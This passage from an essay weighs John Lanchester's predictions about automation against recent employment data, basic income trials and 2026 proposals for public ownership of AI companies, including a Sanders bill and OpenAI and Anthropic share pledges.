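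In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers the highest risk of automation among 702 occupations, at 99 per cent. Ten years later they expected call centre operators to vanish as well. They also cite *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer service agents became 14 per cent more productive with an AI assistant, and that beginners and less skilled agents gained most. A call centre can use this gain to answer more calls or employ fewer people.

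### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform, and divided them into five groups.

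They found no sign of general job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed. If employment in the most exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed, 100 jobs would have become 110. They became 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Older workers show no similar gap.

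The declines come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Where people use it more for help with a task, employment is flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better with knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is what recent graduates have to offer, than with knowledge that comes from experience. Frey and Osborne had expected beginners to benefit most. AI may well help beginners who have jobs while also giving employers less reason to hire beginners.

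None of this proves that AI is the cause. The gap remains when the economists leave out technology companies and computing jobs, or allow for remote work and higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The ADP customers in the sample also tend to be larger than the average firm. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the gap is smaller in national surveys and describe their results as early indicators.

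Other researchers have found little or no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours by 2024, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. This design is stronger than a comparison of occupations because it identifies who used the technology. But the study covers a short period when models were weaker, and following people already in work is a poor way to detect jobs that employers never advertised.

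*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Another 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. But only about 18 per cent of businesses used AI at all. If all the changes came from those businesses, nearly a quarter of them saw an effect.

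Kharazian (2026) claims more than the evidence supports in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*. He matched company spending to staff records at more than 21,000 American firms and found that firms adopting AI had about 10 per cent more staff two years later. Firms that spent little on AI saw no significant change. But the adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and a company that expands with AI may be taking business, and jobs, from a competitor. Kharazian also works for Ramp, which supplied the spending data.

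The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that tracks the American labour market, again found no clear link between AI and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The expected wave of layoffs did not arrive that year either. Goldman Sachs thinks it is delayed and expects hiring and firing to stay low for another year, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

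These findings can be reconciled. Total employment can hold up, and people with jobs can keep them, while young people have a harder time finding a first office job. That harm is much smaller than the one Lanchester described in 2015. It also falls on different people than Frey and Osborne predicted. They expected automation to affect mainly low-paid workers with little education, and rated software engineers as safe.

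### Lanchester's later forecast

Lanchester had become more cautious by December 2025, when he set out four possible futures for AI in the London Review of Books. AI might disappoint so badly that everyone gives up on it. He thought this the least likely, because AI was already having effects. A rogue superintelligence might destroy humanity. Self-improving machines might bring cheap energy, new medicines and an end to hunger. Or AI might matter about as much as electricity or the internet, making it a "normal technology", a phrase he took from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

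He thought the last outcome was the most likely, partly because it had already begun. In that outcome, some jobs disappear, especially entry-level office jobs, while other work becomes more valuable and many fields hardly change. He said young people were already noticing the effect and freelance rates had fallen in some areas. The payroll data published since then fit this description well.

Lanchester gave two reasons for expecting things to stay normal. The first was that computer intelligence is inherently limited, which looks doubtful after another year of rapid progress. The second was that people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. The employment evidence supports the second reason, though slow adoption would delay large job losses without preventing them.

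He also promised readers a clear answer, writing that by 2035 people will be extinct, close to unimaginable prosperity, or "kind of the same, but more so". His first forecast, which covered two decades, also ends that year.

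## Ownership, basic income and the power to choose

If jobs disappear slowly, governments have time to decide who should bear the losses. In 2015 Lanchester complained that the people building the technology spoke as if there were nothing to decide. His main example was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who told the *Financial Times* in October 2014 that nobody could wish these changes away. Page expected falling prices to make up for much of the disruption to jobs. The typical home in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, then cost over a million dollars, and he saw no reason it should not cost $50,000.

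Cheaper goods do little for people whose wages have stopped, and falling prices make debts harder to repay. A family that borrowed $800,000 for a house in Palo Alto would still owe $800,000 after the house's value fell to $50,000.

Lanchester says robots will take all the jobs only "if we decide to let them". Voters in a democracy certainly have the power to tax, slow or redirect automation, but it is much less certain that they would use it to build the William Morris future he hopes for. His only reason for thinking this possible is that capitalism with robots may be "too grim to be politically viable". But people who find life too grim can also vote for tariffs, a ban on the machines or a strongman, and Lanchester names no institution that would steer them towards shared ownership instead.

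### Can a society refuse?

Robin Prior, a reader in San Diego, disagreed in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2015). Prior wrote that one might as well say devastating climate change will happen only if people decide to let it. People can understand a danger, and even know the remedy, and still fail to act together. Prior put the chance of governments doing anything about intelligent machines at close to zero, because a few people stood to make more money from them than Croesus could have dreamed of.

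The comparison with climate change is right about the motive, but the two problems differ. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world, so every country is tempted to wait for the others. Taxing the owners of robots raises money that a country can spend on its own citizens straight away, though it may lose some if the owners move abroad. Workers who lose their jobs can also vote at the next election, whereas many of the people climate change will hurt most are not yet born.

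Events in 2026 count a little against Prior. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) describes an American revolt against new data centres whose supporters range from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas. People can evidently obstruct this technology when they want to. But many local objections are about electricity, water and noise, so the revolt is weak evidence that people would organise to protect jobs.

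Other readers liked Lanchester's ending. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *The place of sociology in the Second Machine Age*, praised the essay for the "repoliticisation" of a question that others had presented as narrowly technical. He wanted sociologists to help work out what might follow if the jobs went, but doubted that universities would reward speculative work. In Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine, the editor Matthew Boudway read the essay as explaining why technology may one day force a choice between capitalism and democracy. That inference is reasonable, because if most income comes from robots and most voters own none, the majority has a reason to vote against the owners. But voters can tax profits heavily without abolishing private ownership, so they would have to choose between capitalism and democracy only if the owners were powerful enough to block the tax.

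In *The communist mode*, the Australian Marxist Humphrey McQueen (2015) welcomes Lanchester's call for new forms of ownership, but calls it wishful thinking to hope that grim conditions will bring them about. Capitalism has been grim for 250 years, he writes, and it survives because property owners hold state power. He repeats a story about trappers who put sugar inside a coconut with a narrow hole. A monkey reaches in and grabs the sugar, then can't pull its closed fist back out, though it could escape by letting go. McQueen expects capitalists to hold on in the same way.

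The historical record is more mixed than that, since Britain's Labour Party won the 1945 election and then took the coal mines and railways into public ownership. But McQueen is right that Lanchester skips the hard part, which is how such a change would come about. William Morris addressed it in his novel *News from Nowhere* (1890), where the happy future England emerges from a massacre in Trafalgar Square, a general strike and a civil war.

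McQueen also objects that adding robots spoils Morris's vision, because Morris thought art was the only work fit for people. Lanchester is closer to Morris's novel on this point, since in it machines do the work that would be irksome by hand and people do the work they enjoy.

### The 2019 case for basic income

Lanchester argued for universal basic income (UBI) in *Good New Idea* (July 2019), an essay reviewing a different set of books, including Annie Lowrey's *Give People Money* and Guy Standing's *Basic Income*. He describes a regular, unconditional payment that is large enough to prevent destitution but small enough that people still want to work.

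Lanchester's argument would hold even with full employment. He writes that nobody needs to believe in an imminent "job apocalypse" to see that machines will do more of the work and people less.

Lanchester begins with the trap facing people who move from benefits into work. In Britain they could lose up to 80p of every pound they earned, which could leave them with £1.64 an hour on the 2019 minimum wage. People keep a basic income when they take a job. It also makes a bad job easier to turn down, which he thinks would restore some of workers' lost bargaining power.

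He then turns to unpaid care, most of which women do. He borrows a puzzle from the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, in which a man marries his housekeeper and national income falls, although she keeps doing the same work. Ageing populations will need much more care, and a UBI would pay carers something for it.

Security matters to him partly because money worries make it harder for people to think clearly. In an experiment at a New Jersey shopping mall, researchers asked people to imagine a car repair and then tested their reasoning. Poorer people did as well as richer ones when the repair cost $150, but much worse when it cost $1,500.

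Much of his evidence comes from Alaska and Kenya. Nearly every resident of Alaska receives an annual cheque, typically about $1,400, and studies found no harm to employment. In Kenya the charity GiveDirectly gave poor households $404 or $1,525. Their assets grew by 58 per cent, and their children became 42 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating. The results are impressive, but neither scheme is a UBI as Lanchester defines it. The Kenyan households received lump sums, and $1,400 a year is too little to keep anyone in Alaska out of destitution.

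### Too small or too expensive

In a letter to the *London Review of Books*, Anna Coote of the New Economics Foundation and Ian Gough of the London School of Economics objected that every basic income scheme so far had paid only selected people or paid everyone very little, and usually for a limited time. They quoted the researcher Luke Martinelli: "An affordable UBI is inadequate and an adequate UBI is unaffordable."

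A basic income large enough to live on needs a tax rate high enough to affect how people behave. Suppose a flat tax on all income funds a payment of *B* per person, and average income per person is *A*. The tax rate has to be *B*/*A*, so a payment worth 25 per cent of average income needs a 25 per cent tax, on top of the taxes that fund schools and hospitals. The scheme transfers money from people with above-average incomes to people with below-average incomes. Governments can reduce the extra tax by scrapping existing benefits and tax allowances.

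The Royal Society of Arts scheme that Lanchester cites does this. It would pay adults £71 a week and pensioners £143, keep housing and disability benefits, and cost an extra £9.8 billion to £16.4 billion a year. Britain could afford that. But an unemployed adult already received £73.10 a week in 2019, so the scheme would remove the conditions without raising the payment. The former union leader Andy Stern's plan to pay every American adult $1,000 a month is closer to Lanchester's definition. It would cost $2.7 trillion a year, about three-fifths of what the federal government spent in 2019.

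Coote and Gough would rather spend the money on universal basic services, collective provision for needs everyone shares. Services work better than cash where people's needs vary widely. A payment of £71 a week would barely help someone who needs constant care, but a public service can give that person far more than it gives a healthy neighbour. Cash better serves Lanchester's aim of helping people refuse bad work, because they can use it for any bill after they quit.

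Coote and Gough are less fair when they suggest that the most affordable version of basic income abolishes the welfare state. Lanchester himself had condemned that version as "deeply vindictive", and the Royal Society of Arts scheme keeps part of the existing system.

His largest doubt is about the economy as a whole. Trials show what individuals do with cash, but companies still have to earn the money that pays for it. He admits that nobody knows how employers and workers would respond if everyone received a universal basic income, and he would start with a small payment to find out.

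### What the cash trials found

Researchers have since published results from much larger trials than most of those Lanchester could use.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017 to 2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year |
| Kenya, from 2018 | About 23,000 people in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month for two or twelve years, or about $500 at once | No change in total work, but a move from wage work to self-employment |
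| Texas and Illinois, 2020 to 2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 1.3 fewer hours a week |

The American trial is the most useful for rich countries. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who received only $50 a month. Relative to this group, the recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year, or about 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. The share working or looking for work fell by two percentage points, and the time they spent on leisure increased more than any other use of time. Lanchester was too confident that cash would not reduce work, but the people who predicted a mass exit from employment were much further from the truth.

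Whether shorter hours are a drawback is partly a matter of taste. Martin Ryle, whose letter appeared below Coote and Gough's, thought the best case for a UBI was that it could shorten the working week and reduce the total amount of work.

Vivalt and colleagues also found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, even though they asked detailed questions about it. This result is more awkward for Lanchester, because if cash lets people hold out for better work, some improvement should have shown up after three years. He could reply that employers might offer better terms if the whole workforce had a basic income, which a trial with a thousand recipients scattered across two states could not test.

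The Kenyan trial comes closest to meeting Coote and Gough's objection, because every adult in a chosen village receives the money, in some villages for twelve years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that people there did not work less, but many moved from working for others to running their own businesses. Those businesses did better when people were promised twelve years of payments rather than two, although both groups had received the same amount so far. This is a reason to be careful with short trials, since people plan differently when they know the money will stop soon. Results from rural Kenya are also hard to apply to Britain, where $22.50 is not enough to start a business.

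The Finnish gain is small, and a change to the country's unemployment rules halfway through the trial makes it hard to interpret.

Dennis Egger and colleagues (2022) came closer to answering Lanchester's question about the whole economy. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, they studied more than 10,000 poor Kenyan households that had received about $1,000 each, and their neighbours. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off, and prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent. But the money came from donors abroad. A national UBI would have to raise it by taxing the same economy, which none of these trials did.

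### Who owns the machines

A tax-funded universal basic income can leave the ownership of shares and robots unchanged. "The Robots Are Coming" called instead for a change in who owns and controls the machines. The difference matters more if labour's share of income keeps falling, because taxes on wages would then cover less and less of the cost of a basic income.

Alaska's payments come from property that its residents hold in common. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund invests in shares, bonds and real estate around the world and is now worth more than $80 billion. Residents received their first dividend in 1982. They share in the profits of thousands of companies but do not run any of them, so the fund provides only the shared proceeds Lanchester describes, not the shared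 control.

Common ownership doesn't guarantee the payment either. Lanchester notes that Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to reduce the state's deficit and did not win re-election. The cuts continued after Walker left, and in 2025 each resident received $1,000.

In 2019 Lanchester suggested that other public resources, including "the data we generate", could pay for a basic income in the same way. Sanders made a similar argument in June 2026 when he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. He said that AI companies had built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of millions, so the public should own a half share in them. The bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated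 by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend would give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But large technology companies pay shareholders far less than 5 per cent, and Alphabet and Nvidia each pay well under 1 per cent of their share price a year. The commission would have to either make companies pay out much more, leaving them less to invest, or sell some of its shares. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, the public's half of the companies would shrink to about a quarter in fourteen years.

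OpenAI has discussed a much smaller transfer. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes an April 2026 policy paper in which the company proposed a public wealth fund. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that by July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, and that its executives had suggested Alaska's fund as a model. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. A 5 per cent dividend on that would be about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave up 5 per cent of its shares instead of half, the dividend would be about $100.

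Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, announced in October that it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. But the fund would be part of the company, and *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has decided who would choose the beneficiaries. This arrangement is closer to corporate philanthropy than to the ownership Lanchester wanted.

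Public stakes also create a conflict of interest. Donald Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a government with half the shares would have every incentive to keep the companies from failing. Ethan Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that this may be part of the attraction for OpenAI and Anthropic, which may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A 5 per cent stake therefore looks like a poor bargain for the public, because it would give the government a reason to be lenient with the companies in return for a few dollars per person and hardly any votes. Sanders's plan has the same conflict, but it would at least give the public real control and a noticeable income.

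Congress has not passed the bill, so Prior's prediction that governments would do nothing has held up so far on this point. But Lanchester's complaint that nobody mentions the socialist option is out of date. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026), Stanciuc reports that 69 per cent of survey respondents supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. Even Donald Trump has said that making the public partners in AI would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Lanchester expected shared ownership to become possible only once the alternative became unbearable, but these proposals arrived while most people still had jobs.

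An American fund would pay only Americans. For Britain, Lanchester's own country, Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth from them. Britain has no AI company the size of OpenAI whose shares it could tax, so it would probably have to buy its stake.
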